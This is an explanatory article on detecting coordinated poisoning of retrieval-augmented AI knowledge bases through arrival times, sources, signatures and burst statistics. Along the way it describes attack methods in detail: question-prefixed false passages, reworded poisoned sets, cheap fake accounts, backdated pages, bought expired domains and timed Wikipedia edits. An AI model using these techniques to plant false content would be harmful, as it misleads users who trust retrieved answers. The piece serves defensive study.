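# Detecting coordinated poisoning of AI knowledge bases from metadata

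## How a knowledge base is poisoned, and why coordination leaves traces

Many AI systems search a collection of documents, called a knowledge base, before they answer. Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity search web pages, Clinfo.AI searches the medical literature, and companies build assistants that search their own manuals and records. Anyone who can add documents to a knowledge base has some influence over the answers, and an attacker who adds several false documents can often choose the answer to a particular question. This is called poisoning. A campaign is a set of poisoned documents that one attacker, or a group acting together, adds for one purpose.

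A defender can look for a poisoning campaign by judging whether each document is true. Another method is to check, without judging truth, whether a group of documents shows signs of a common origin, such as arriving together, coming from connected sources, linking to one another, or being unusually similar in meaning. Whether this second method can work depends on how the AI system finds documents and what an attacker has to do to get documents into the results.

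### Answering from retrieved documents

The usual design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system retrieves documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) introduced the name. A language model stores facts in its trained parameters, which makes the facts hard to update and the model's answers hard to trace to a source. RAG keeps facts in a separate collection that the operator can change without retraining the model.

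Before anyone asks a question, the operator splits each document into short passages, because a long document covers too many subjects to match any one question well. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) split the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21,015,324 separate passages of 100 words each. Researchers usually count each passage as a document.

A neural network called an embedding model then turns every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meaning get similar lists. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an embedding model that produces 768 numbers per document.

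When a question arrives, the system computes an embedding for it too and compares that list with the stored ones. The common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of a when drawn as an arrow. The result is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, with lists of two numbers, a question at (1, 2) has a similarity of 1 with a passage at (2, 4), 0.8 with a passage at (2, 1) and 0 with a passage at (2, −1). The system ranks the passages by this score and keeps the top few, often five or ten, as the retrieved set.

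Finally, the system pastes the retrieved passages into a prompt. Zou and colleagues instruct the model to answer from the passages and to say "I don't know" if they don't contain the answer. Their prompt includes the text of the passages but not who wrote them or when they appeared. The model therefore answers from five passages out of 21 million and has no way to tell whether all five came from the same source on the same day.

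### What an attacker puts in

An attacker can add text to a knowledge base by editing Wikipedia, if the operator collects pages from it, or by publishing websites and waiting for the operator's crawler to collect them. An insider can add files directly to a company's private collection.

Zou and colleagues identified two conditions that a poisoned document must meet once it is in the knowledge base. It must rank high enough for the target question to be retrieved (the retrieval condition), and it must then lead the model to the attacker's answer (the generation condition). Their attack uses a separate piece of text for each condition and joins the two. For the generation condition, they asked GPT-4 to write about 30 words of false text supporting the attacker's answer, for example that Tim Cook has left Apple to become chief executive of OpenAI. For the retrieval condition, they put the target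 question, "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", in front of that text, because no text is closer to a question than the question itself. This version of the attack needs no access to the embedding model, the language model or the other documents.

The attack works best with both pieces. When the researchers inserted only the question, the system retrieved all five copies, but the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions that get the attacker's answer, was 3%. When they inserted only the false passages, the system retrieved about half of them and the success rate was 69%. With the pieces joined, it was 97%.

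Reaching that 97% took five poisoned documents per question in a knowledge base of 2,681,468 documents. Five documents are about two in a million, too few for an operator to notice in a sample. But the system retrieved five documents for each question, and on average 96% of those were poisoned. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu, 2027) builds on the fact that a campaign can be a negligible share of the knowledge base and still make up most of what the model reads. An operator wouldn't learn of the attack from complaints about other answers either. Zou and colleagues checked 1,000 unrelated questions and found that the system retrieved poisoned documents for 0.3% of them and that no answers changed.

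Inserting several poisoned documents works better than inserting one. Zou and colleagues varied the number of poisoned documents among the five retrieved, and the attack success rate was 48% with one, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. Li and colleagues ran a more controlled test on a different model, keeping the question and the honest evidence fixed. The rate was 6% with no poisoned document (the model sometimes gives the attacker's answer by mistake), 48% with one, 54% with two and 58% with three. The first document had a large effect in both experiments, but additional ones raised the rate much less in the second. Attackers also insert several because some may not rank high enough to be retrieved. Operators can't easily dilute the attack by retrieving more documents. With 50 documents retrieved and about 10% of them poisoned, the attack still succeeded on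 41% of questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that tests the ability to combine facts.

The 97% figure is out of date, partly because Google has withdrawn PaLM 2, the model used to measure it. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack with GPT-4o-mini and measured a success rate of 62%. Across ten models of that time, the rate ranged from 54% to 76%. When they added more documents with the correct answer to the knowledge base, the rate fell to 11% with a medium addition and 3% with a large one, mainly because legitimate documents filled the retrieved set. The attack therefore works best on topics with few legitimate documents. On a well-covered topic, an attacker has to outrank many good documents, and the obvious way to do that is to write more poisoned ones or match them more closely to the question. Either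 choice makes the campaign more conspicuous.

### The argument from coordination

The case for finding campaigns without checking facts rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. A campaign needs several documents to succeed reliably.
2. The system has to retrieve those documents for the same question, and they have to support the same answer.
3. One party, or people acting together, has to place them.
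4. So the documents will share more with one another, in meaning, timing, source or links, than the same number of independent documents would.

Retrieval is the firmest requirement, because a document that is never retrieved has no effect. It also limits how far apart an attacker can spread documents that must all be close to the same question. If two documents each have a cosine similarity of at least c with the question, the angle between them is at most the sum of their angles with the question. Their similarity to each other is therefore at least 2c² − 1, which is 0.62 for c = 0.9.

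The main weakness of this argument is that the same bound applies to honest documents that answer the question. Jin and colleagues embedded 2.68 million honest documents together with poisoned ones for 100 questions. Poisoned documents for the same question were consistently very similar to one another, while the similarity between randomly chosen honest documents varied widely. This is an easy comparison, since most random pairs concern unrelated subjects. In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim (2026) made a harder comparison, using honest passages on the same topic. A similarity threshold of 0.90 caught 98.6% of their poisoned groups but also flagged 12.1% of the honest pairs.

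Shared wording is a much weaker trace of coordination than shared meaning. Lee and Kim had a language model write six passages supporting one false answer, each phrased differently. A filter that flagged passages with at least 60% of their words in common caught every group of near-identical copies and none of the reworded groups. Rewording also made the attack more effective. When six of the ten retrieved passages were poisoned, near-identical copies produced the attacker's answer in 4.0% of cases, compared with 22.8% for reworded passages. An attacker therefore has good reason to vary the wording, but the passages must still all support the same false answer.

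Attackers do not always need several documents. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an attack limited to one poisoned text per question. Sometimes the attacker need not add a document at all. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied agents that run many web searches and write a report from the results. Because these agents return to the same few Reddit threads and Wikipedia pages, adding as few as 13 words to one such page could be enough for the agents to retrieve the attacker's text in 57% to 76% of runs on a topic. Such an attack leaves no new documents to group or count. The premise that attackers need several documents has some support for attacks like PoisonedRAG. Jin and colleagues tested attackers who used fewer or less similar documents to evade their detector.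 Some largely evaded it, but their attack success rates dropped.

One party places the documents, almost by definition, but their metadata may not show it. An attacker can pose as several unrelated people or sites, using false identities that security researchers call Sybils. The attacker can also wait between documents and buy hosting in different places, as the operators of some networks of false news sites do. Each of these measures takes time or money, and how useful a trace is depends on how much an attacker must spend to hide it.

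Similarities between documents don't prove a coordinated attack, because honest documents are often not independent. Newspapers reprint the same agency report within the hour, and a product launch brings a week of similar reviews. Splitting documents also creates groups that look suspicious, since ten passages cut from one long article share a source, an arrival time and a subject. Li and colleagues call the overlap in meaning among honest documents "benign co-relevance" and consider distinguishing it from an attack the central difficulty for a detector that looks at one question at a time. Shared features are evidence of a campaign only to the extent that honest documents on the same topic seldom share them. A defender has to measure how often they do, topic by topic if possible.

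### Where metadata ends

Metadata is what is known about a document apart from its text. Arrival times, sources and links are metadata in the strict sense. A defender could record all three and look for coordination in them without reading any document's text.

Embeddings do not count as metadata, because the embedding model computes them from the text and much of the text can be recovered from them. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a model to guess a text from its embedding, then repeatedly correct the guess by comparing its embedding with the target. They recovered 92% of 32-token texts word for word (a token is a word or a piece of one). Longer texts are harder to recover exactly. On an OpenAI embedding model, the rate was 61% for texts of about 32 tokens and 8% for texts of about 81, though the longer reconstructions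 still had most of the words right. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tried a lighter version of the method on a newer OpenAI model with texts of 60 to 80 characters, and recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones exactly. An operator who deletes the documents but keeps their embeddings still has much of the content, and a detector that clusters embeddings uses that content in compressed form.

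Clustering still fits with the study of times, sources and links because it also tests whether documents belong together. As Li and colleagues point out, it measures coordination rather than truth, so a tight cluster of true statements scores as high as a tight cluster of false ones.

One reason a defender might stop trying to judge whether documents are true is that false ones no longer read badly. Zou and colleagues tried to catch their own poisoned documents by perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, because they expected tampered text to look odd. But GPT-4 had written the false passages in ordinary prose, and any threshold strict enough to catch most of them also flagged a large share of the honest documents. They also tried removing exact duplicates, but the attack success rate didn't change.

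A fluent falsehood is still easy to reject for anyone who knows the facts, but operators use RAG largely because the model lacks that knowledge. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a small model answered 15.5% of the questions correctly on its own and 32.8% when given unpoisoned documents. Larger models have learned far more facts, and a good one would reject the claim that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. But its training doesn't cover last week's change to a company's refund policy, or anything else that happened after the training ended. Checking a document against others in the same knowledge base does not help much if the attacker wrote most of the relevant ones.

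Some questions have no settled answer to check against. The research agents that Zhang and colleagues attacked were advising on investments, antivirus software and restaurants. "This is the best Mexican restaurant near Austin" is an opinion, so a fact-checker can do little to verify it. But if six accounts created on the same day all express that opinion, their shared creation date is evidence that they may be coordinated.

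A detector that ignores whether documents are true has serious limits. It misses a single false document from an established source, as well as an honest mistake that many people repeat independently. If a public health agency publishes twenty accurate pages about a new vaccine in one afternoon, the detector can flag them on every signal it uses. It also cannot determine which answer is right once it has found a suspicious group, so a person or another system has to check the documents before the operator deletes them.

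### An example knowledge base

Methods are easier to compare on one set of round numbers. Suppose a knowledge base holds 2 million documents on 10,000 topics and takes in 20,000 new ones a day. If the topics are equal in size, each has 200 documents and gains two a day. An attacker then adds six documents on one topic, all supporting the same false answer. Lee and Kim chose six so that a campaign would dominate a set of ten retrieved documents.

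The six documents make up three in a million of the whole knowledge base but about 3% of the documents on their topic. If they outrank the honest documents, they fill a retrieved set of five and take six places in a set of ten. If they all arrive on one day, total intake rises by 0.03%, which nobody would notice, but the topic gains eight documents instead of its usual two. If they arrive a week apart, the topic gains three documents instead of two on six separate days, and ordinary variation often produces days like that.

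Real topics differ greatly in size. A national election may bring hundreds of documents a day and an obscure mineral one a year, so the same six documents would be hard to notice in coverage of the election but would stand out among those on the mineral.

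## What to record about each document, and what an attacker can fake

A defender can notice that six documents on one topic arrived on the same day only if the system recorded when each one arrived. Common tools don't always record such details. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, point out that FAISS, a library for searching embeddings, doesn't track who owns a document or who may add one, so the surrounding software has to. According to Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Knowledge Base or RAG Data Source Tampering*, a guide to detecting tampering on an Amazon service, the default log there covers changes to settings but not the direct addition or deletion of documents. A defender often can't reconstruct these facts later, so the system should store them at ingestion, when a document enters the knowledge base.

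### Observed and declared records

Observed records are metadata the defender measures itself, such as the time its crawler first fetched a page. Declared records come from the document or its source, such as the publication date printed on a page. An attacker can write anything in a declared record, but changing an observed record usually requires spending time or money, or breaking into the defender's systems.

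| Field | Kind | What faking it takes |
|---|---|---|
| First-seen time of each page and version | Observed | An attacker can delay it but not move it into the past |
| Claimed date | Declared | Typing a different date |
| Account or domain that supplied the document | Observed | Opening a new one cheaply, or buying, stealing or growing an old one |
| Ingestion channel and batch | Observed | Getting write access to a more trusted channel |
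| Document version, stored as a hash | Observed | Breaking into the defender's database |
| Parent document of each chunk (passage) | Observed | Breaking into the defender's database |
| Outgoing links | Declared | Editing a page the attacker controls |
| Hosting and domain registration | Server address and registration date observed, owner's name declared | Paying for separate hosting and for domains with different histories |
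| Embedding-model version | Observed | Breaking into the defender's database |
| Log of queries that retrieved the document | Observed | Sending the system many artificial queries |

An attacker can easily forge a printed date, and a recent date can make a language model rank a passage higher. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, had language models rank 100 passages for each query, then put an invented publication date in front of every passage. The lowest-ranked passage got 1 January 2025, and each passage above it got a date one year earlier, back to 1926 for the top one. When the models ranked the lists again, all seven favoured the passages that looked newer, and one passage moved 95 places. The average movement was only 1.8 to 5.3 places. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the effect on current models is uncertain. An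 attacker might also backdate pages to make a sudden campaign look like years of independent writing. Google estimates the dates in its search results from several factors because any single one can be wrong.

The first-seen time is harder to manipulate, but the defender should also record when the crawler last visited without finding the page. The page appeared between those two times. Without the earlier one, a crawler that starts on a new site and collects ten years of old pages in an afternoon will seem to have found a burst of new ones. An attacker can also publish a harmless page, wait for the crawler to record it and then replace the text. The defender should therefore store a hash of each version, which is a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does, along with the time the crawler first saw that version.

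New accounts are cheap. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports what vendors charge for the text-message verification needed to open a fake account. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, so one account for each of six poisoned documents would cost about $1.60 in the United States or $30 in Japan. Fake US Facebook accounts passed verification 21% of the time with one big vendor and over 90% with another. These prices don't cover accounts with years of ordinary activity, which an attacker has to find for sale, steal or maintain for years.

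An attacker can also buy an old domain cheaply. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined training datasets that consist of lists of image addresses. Many of the domains had expired, and anyone could buy them and serve different images from the same addresses. For $60 a year, a buyer could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. A knowledge base that uses a domain's age as a sign of trustworthiness has the same weakness.

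Carlini and colleagues also checked whether someone had already done this by looking for domains that had changed both content and owner. Changed content alone was too common to serve as a warning, because within nine months 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains in LAION-400M hosted at least one changed image. In a smaller dataset of 3.3 million images, the check flagged one domain, whose new owner was only showing advertisements. A stricter test that counted any change to an image file flagged two more, but their registrations had lapsed and the owners were the same. Changed text together with a new registration is therefore rare enough to be worth checking, provided the defender has stored both.

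### Channels, chunks and logs

The ingestion channel is how a document came in, such as through a web crawl, an upload form or a shared company folder. The receiving software sets this field, so an attacker can't change it by wording a document differently. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help? (2026)* tested a rule under which an entry's content could lower its trust score but never raise it above a ceiling for its channel. With a ceiling of 0.2, even 50 false entries failed to overturn a belief that four trusted entries supported. When content alone set the score, one false entry overturned it. The protection failed for channels with a ceiling above about 0.55, and the experiment assumed that somebody had already rated every channel correctly.

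A batch number identifies the documents that one ingestion job added, so an operator can withdraw them together. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a design for the stored memory of AI agents, attaches a similar record to every entry. The record shows which agent created the entry, through which interface, how trusted the agent was at the time, and every later change with its date.

Each chunk needs a pointer to its parent document, or ten passages from one article will look like ten sources. Anything else the system derives from a document needs the pointer too. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested a system that searches UK building guidance and also builds a graph of the things the documents mention, with a written description of each. A filter blocked passages from any document missing from a list of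 approved files and their hashes. The study left a legitimate amendment off the list to test whether the filter would reduce accuracy, and found no measurable loss. This was because the graph descriptions carried no record of their source, so the amendment's wording still reached the model through them, as did poisoned text. The amendment's wording got through on 14 of the 16 questions where it was possible to tell.

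The embedding-model version matters because similarity scores between embeddings from different models are meaningless. An operator who changes models and recomputes every embedding must keep the original first-seen times, or the whole collection will appear to have arrived that day.

The last field is a log of the queries that retrieved each document, which grows after ingestion. An investigator can use it to identify pages that surface for only one narrow question and to trace a bad answer back to the documents retrieved for it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes two methods that trace false answers to the passages responsible. It found only four works mainly about the integrity and provenance of the knowledge base, compared with 64 mainly about attacks.

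An insider who can edit these records can hide a campaign, so the records need protection too. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other partners, recommends a signed ledger that lets people add entries but not change old ones unnoticed.

### One page through the list

Suppose a crawler finds a page on a gardening site which states that a certain weedkiller is safe beside fish ponds. The crawler fetches the page on 14 October 2026, having found nothing at that address on its previous visit, on 7 October. The date printed on the page is 3 March 2024. The crawler's records of the domain go back to 2015, but the domain registry lists a new registration from August 2026. The system stores the channel (general web crawl), the batch number, a hash of the text, the page's two outgoing links, its server address and the embedding-model version. It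 splits the page into three chunks and labels each with the page's identifier. Over the next month, it retrieves the page for 31 questions, all about that weedkiller and ponds.

The page has been at its address for a week at most, so either the printed date is false or the site moved an older page. If the records show the same hash at another address in 2024, the site probably moved the page. The domain's eleven-year history may belong to a previous owner, or the current owner may have forgotten to renew the registration. None of this makes the claim about fish ponds false, and many legitimate pages have similar inconsistencies. The record is useful for comparing pages. If five other new pages make the same claim, and their domains were also registered in August 2026, the defender has a reason to examine all six together.

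### Signed provenance

A document's provenance is where it came from and who has handled it. A digital signature lets a defender check part of that history instead of taking the source's word. The supplier computes the signature from the document with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text.

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) applied this idea to government knowledge bases. The paper has two versions with the same name but different methods. The findings on provenance come from the early version, which checks signatures. The later version evaluates content by extracting figures such as tax deductions from documents and comparing them across sources.

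There, each document d arrives with an attestation:

A(d) = ⟨h, s, τ, k, t, σ⟩

Here h is a hash of the text, s the source, τ a trust score for that source, k an identifier for the signing key, t a time and σ the signature. The trust score is 1.0 for laws and regulations, 0.8 for agency publications, 0.6 for reports and memos, 0.3 for public comments and 0.1 for unsigned or unknown material. The signature covers h, s and t but not τ, so the operator should take the trust score from its own list. The signer also chooses t, so even a signed date is a declared record.

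At ingestion, the system rejects documents whose signature is missing or invalid. At retrieval, it multiplies each document's similarity to the question by its trust score:

score = similarity × τ^α

The operator sets α to control how much trust affects a document's score. With α = 1, a regulation with a similarity of 0.70 keeps a score of 0.70, while a public comment with a similarity of 0.95 drops to 0.29. With α = 0.2, the comment scores 0.75 and ranks first. Both settings lower the scores of honest public comments as well as poisoned ones.

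Patil tested the system on 500 Wikipedia passages, 63 attack documents and 200 questions. Checking signatures at ingestion cut the attack success rate from 13.0% to 0% for outsiders with no signature, and from 8.0% to 0% for outsiders with forged ones. For insiders with valid keys, the rate was 8.0% both with the check and with no defence. For insiders who also tailored their documents to the defence, it was 11.0% either way. The test was small and only simulated the signatures, but the result for insiders hardly depends on either limitation, since the system admits anything with a valid signature.

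The full system stopped those insiders with extra checks, which rely on content because they compare a new document's embedding with existing ones. It still missed insiders who replaced existing documents with copies that differed by one number, and these attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time. Patil proposes storing a hash of every approved document and requiring a new attestation for any change.

A theorem in the same paper is less convincing. It bounds outsiders' success rate at (1 − p) times the rate with no defence, where p is the share of documents with valid attestations. But Zou and colleagues needed only five documents among 2.7 million. If a system where 99% of documents are signed still accepts new unsigned ones, an attacker can add five of those and may succeed as often as before. Refusing unsigned documents therefore protects the system much more than having a high share of signed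 ones.

The checks take an estimated 6 milliseconds and 384 bytes per document, so the example knowledge base would need two minutes a day to check its 20,000 new documents. The larger obstacle is that most government documents don't have such signatures yet, and web pages are even less likely to have them.

### What provenance proves

A valid signature shows whose key signed a document, but not whether the supplier is honest. The NSA similarly says that content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits, help establish that a file is authentic but not that it is true. A signature also doesn't show that two suppliers are independent. A defender can correctly count six documents signed with one key as having one supplier, but one company can hold six keys under six names.

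Some published results overstate how useful source labels are. In the experiments of Mohanty and colleagues, poisoned documents carried the source label "POISONED" and got a trust value of 0.1, while ordinary documents got 0.5. The researchers call this unrealistic, because a system that could label poison on arrival would not need a defence, and an attacker can defeat it by using an ordinary label. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) reports the same flaw in its main experiment, where only poisoned entries had the label "untrusted", and adds tests on collections with mixed labels.

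### Company stores, open stores and live search

How much of this record a defender can keep depends on who can write to the knowledge base. A company knowledge base has few writers, and each has to log in, so the defender can record every identity. Elastic has a rule that raises an alert the first time an identity changes a knowledge base or its data source, but routine maintenance by a new employee or a new script also triggers it. At this scale, requiring approval for every document is also practical. In He's system, for example, an official amendment isn't added until somebody approves it. The main dangers are stolen credentials, dishonest insiders and imported material. *DenialRAG* (2026) lists company wikis, shared documentation and third-party imports as entry points for attackers.

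An open store that accepts user submissions has just as complete a log, because every upload passes through its servers. But the identities in the log are weak evidence of who uploaded a document when a new account costs a few cents. Account age and past activity are then more useful than the account name.

Many operators copy an open store that somebody else runs, and they should copy its edit history too. Carlini and colleagues found that the official snapshots of English Wikipedia, which start on the 1st and 20th of each month, copy articles in a predictable order. An attacker can make a false edit just before the snapshot reaches an article, and the edit stays in the snapshot even if volunteers revert it on the site within minutes, as they usually do with vandalism. An operator who stores the time of each article's last edit can hold back very recent changes until editors have had time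 to review them.

A system that searches the live web has the least metadata to work with. It gets a few results from somebody else's search engine and has to answer within seconds. For most pages, the first-seen time is the moment of the question, so a page from 2015 looks as new as one published that morning. The search engine may have years of crawl history, but the defender usually receives only an address, an extract and perhaps an estimated date. The defender can look up a domain's registration immediately and log every result to build its own history. That log grows fastest for pages that come up often, such as the Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles that research agents keep returning to. On an obscure topic, the defender may not have seen any of the retrieved pages before the first question.

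## Detecting bursts of arrivals

A burst is a period when documents on one topic, or from one source, arrive much faster than usual. To find bursts, a defender needs a record of when each document was first seen, so the method suits a knowledge base that the operator fills over months better than a system that searches the live web. The defender divides arrivals into streams by topic or source, estimates each stream's usual rate, counts the new documents in a window such as a day, and raises an alarm when a count is too high to be likely by chance.

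### Streams, rates and windows

Counting arrivals by source requires only metadata, but an attacker who publishes six documents on six websites adds just one to each site's count. Counting by topic groups the six together, since they must all match the same question. But topic labels usually come from the text or its embedding, so counting by topic usually requires more than metadata.

The usual rate can be an average over the past few weeks, counting parent documents rather than chunks. The estimate is rough for small topics. In the example knowledge base, a topic gains two documents a day, so four weeks of history contain about 56. The estimated rate will typically be off by about 0.3 documents a day.

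The simplest test assumes that documents arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate. The number in a window then follows a Poisson distribution. If the average is λ, the chance of k or more arrivals is:

P(X ≥ k) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λ^i / i!, summing over i from 0 to k − 1

If a topic gains an average of two documents a day, eight or more will arrive by chance on 0.11% of days. A defender who watches 10,000 such topics and flags any that reach eight will get about 11 false alarms a day. If an attacker adds six documents to a topic in one day, the count reaches eight only if at least two honest documents arrive that day, which happens 59% of the time. Underestimating the average rate also causes more false alarms, because a topic that really gains 2.5 documents a day reaches eight about four times as often as one that gains two.

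The threshold has to depend on how quickly the topic normally gains documents. If a topic averages one new document a month, two or more would arrive on the same day by chance on only 0.05% of days. If it averages 50 a day, the daily count typically varies by about seven in either direction, so six extra documents would be hard to notice.

Window length also affects detection. A weekly alarm at 25 documents gives about 50 false alarms a week, compared with 77 for the daily test, but it catches the six documents only 12% of the time because a week's honest arrivals hide them. An hourly alarm at four documents gives one false alarm every two days and always catches six that arrive within the same hour, but it can easily miss six spread over an afternoon. Fixed windows can also split a burst. If three documents arrive before midnight and three after, the chance that the daily test catches them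 falls to about 10%. A defender can avoid this by counting the documents from the past 24 hours each time a new one arrives, though the extra checks produce more false alarms.

Narrower topics help more than any of these adjustments. Suppose the defender divides the same 20,000 daily documents among 100,000 topics, so each gains an average of one every five days. An alarm triggered by four documents on one topic in a day then gives about six false alarms a day across all topics, and always catches six poisoned documents that arrive on the same topic on the same day. All of these figures depend on honest documents arriving independently.

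### When honest documents arrive in clumps

In a Poisson distribution, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. Real arrivals usually vary more. The negative binomial distribution is a common way to allow for this. It has the same mean λ but a variance of λ + λ²/r, where a smaller r means clumpier arrivals. Suppose the example topic still averages two documents a day but has a variance of 6. Then r is 1, and the chance of k or more arrivals in a day is (2/3)^k.

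For eight documents, that chance is 3.9%, so false alarms rise from 11 a day to about 390. The test also catches fewer campaigns, because quiet days are more common and two legitimate documents are less likely to arrive alongside the six poisoned ones.

| Alarm at | False alarms a day, independent arrivals | Campaigns caught | False alarms a day, clumpy arrivals | Campaigns caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
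| 6 documents | 166 | 100% | 878 | 100% |
| 8 documents | 11 | 59% | 390 | 44% |
| 10 documents | 0.5 | 14% | 173 | 20% |
| 17 documents | Almost none | Almost none | 10 | 1% |

To get back to about ten false alarms a day, the defender has to raise the threshold to 17, which makes the test nearly useless against a campaign of six. The variance of 6 is only an illustration, and a defender should measure the actual variance for each topic or type of topic.

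Studies of other kinds of messages and documents suggest that arrivals normally come in bursts. Kleinberg (2002), in *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams*, described the arrival of e-mail and similar documents as "rugged", with rapid flurries and long pauses close together. Li, Fei and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling Review Spam Using Temporal Patterns and Co-bursting Behaviors*, examined 2.8 million restaurant reviews from the Chinese site Dianping. The time between a person's consecutive reviews was most often around 12 minutes or around 24 days, a pattern that a constant rate cannot produce. Both honest and fake reviewers showed this pattern, and the researchers suggest that sales promotions and holidays explain the honest flurries.

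Bursts in a knowledge base can also have other causes. Breaking news brings many articles at once, and dozens of sites may carry the same agency report. An employee may import a folder of old manuals, or a crawler may return to a large site after a long gap and find months of new pages. A burst can also occur without any new interest in a topic, for example when the operator changes the software that assigns documents to topics. Similarly, Kleinberg found that the words "data" and "base" each had a burst in the titles of database research papers in the late 1970s, largely because many authors then wrote "database" as two words.

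### Reducing the false alarms

Ingestion records make some harmless bursts easy to remove. The defender can use batch numbers to exclude known imports from the daily count and review each import as a whole. After a recrawl, the defender can count only pages that were missing on a recent visit. Counting copies of an agency report as one document removes another common cause of harmless bursts, but the defender should still record the number of copies because an attacker may also publish copies.

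Comparing a topic with related ones helps when news affects all of them. Suppose the example topic normally supplies 5% of the documents in a group that gains 40 a day. If the topic gains eight documents on a day when the group gains 46, the chance of a share that large is about 0.2%. If the group gains 160 because of a major event, eight is the expected number. This comparison doesn't help with a story that concerns only one topic, and an attacker can wait for a busy news day to publish.

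The defender can also look at who supplied the documents. *Temporal Opinion Spam Detection by Multivariate Indicative Signals* (Ye, Kumar and Akoglu, 2016) argues that a jump in reviews or ratings isn't enough to show that a product is under attack. Its method tracks one main signal, such as the number of positive reviews. When that signal jumps, the method checks others from the same period, including the share of first-time reviewers, the age of the accounts and whether the gaps between reviews are unusually regular. The defender of a knowledge base could use the same signals for accounts or websites. Six articles from newspapers that the crawler has visited for years are less suspicious than six from sites it first visited that week.

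### Kleinberg's burst model

A daily threshold treats each day separately, so it can miss a moderate rise that lasts for a week or two. It can also split one long burst into several short ones when activity drops for a day. Kleinberg's model addresses both problems by dividing the whole record into the most plausible sequence of normal periods and bursts.

In the model's basic form, a stream is always in one of two states, normal or burst, and the gaps between arrivals tend to be shorter in the burst state. Every possible labelling of the record gets a penalty for fitting the gaps badly, plus a penalty for each change of state. The model chooses the labelling with the lowest total, so it declares a burst only when the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty for changing state.

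This version needs a positive gap between every two arrivals, which a knowledge base can't provide if an ingestion job adds a thousand documents with the same timestamp. Kleinberg's second version works with batches and suits daily counts better. Let d be the number of documents that the whole knowledge base gains on a day, and r the number on the topic of interest. Over the full record, the topic makes up a fraction p₀ of all documents. In a burst, the model expects a larger fraction p₁ = s × p₀, where the defender chooses s. The cost of assigning a day to state i is the negative logarithm of the binomial probability of that day's count:

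cost = −ln [ C(d, r) × pᵢ^r × (1 − pᵢ)^(d − r) ]

Here C(d, r) is the number of ways to choose r documents from d. Entering a burst adds a further γ ln n to a labelling's total, where n is the number of days in the record and γ is usually 1. Leaving a burst adds nothing. To find the labelling with the lowest total, the software works through the days in order and keeps two running totals, one for the best labelling so far that ends in the normal state and one for the best that ends in a burst. For each new day, the only earlier results it needs are the previous day's two totals.

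The example topic normally gains two of the 20,000 new documents each day. With s = 2, labelling a day with r documents as part of a burst lowers the total penalty by about 0.69r − 2. With a year of records, entering a burst adds a penalty of ln 365, or 5.9. For a day with eight documents, the reduction is only 3.5, so that day doesn't count as a burst by itself. A single day needs 12 documents to qualify. With s = 4, the reduction is 1.39r − 6 and nine documents are enough. The model is therefore less sensitive than the daily test to six poisoned documents that arrive together.

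The burst model does better against a longer campaign. If an attacker adds three documents a day for ten days, the topic gains about 50 documents in that time instead of 20. With s = 2, the saving from treating those days as a burst is about 14.7, well above the entry cost of 5.9, and ordinary variation will almost never bring it below that cost. The daily test with a threshold of eight has only a 42% chance of raising an alarm during those ten days. If honest documents arrive independently, the entry cost also limits false bursts to an average of at most one per topic per year, or about 27 a day across 10,000 topics.

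A defender can rank the bursts by weight, the total saving over the days of the burst, and start with the heaviest. The full model also allows more than two states, each with a higher rate than the last, so a short, intense burst can appear inside a long, mild one. Binder's *kleinberg* documents an implementation in R that uses exact arrival times. The implementation dates a burst from the document before the change of state, so that the burst includes the first unusually short gap.

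The model doesn't separate attacks from honest activity. Kleinberg tried it on 34,344 of his own e-mails, and the bursts matched events such as deadlines for grant proposals and exams in the courses he taught. In messages containing the Cornell word for a mid-term exam, the model found a long burst for each of three courses, with two shorter bursts inside it for the course's two exams. These bursts were useful to Kleinberg, who wanted to organise an archive, but they would all be false alarms for a defender searching for poisoning.

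### What burst detection found in fake reviews

The best evidence on bursts as a sign of manipulation comes from online reviews, where sellers buy fake reviews in groups. Ye and colleagues describe an early method by Xie and colleagues (2012) that looked for periods when the number of reviews, the average rating and the share of reviewers who had posted only once all changed together. It targeted fake reviewers who use each account for a single review, because those accounts have no history to examine.

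*Exploiting Burstiness in Reviews for Review Spammer Detection* (Fei, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) studied 210,761 reviews of software on Amazon. It divided each product's history into two-week periods, smoothed the review counts and looked for peaks above the product's own average. Each burst extended from its peak through the neighbouring periods for as long as their counts stayed above average. This low threshold produced 10,251 bursts, far too many for all of them to be attacks.

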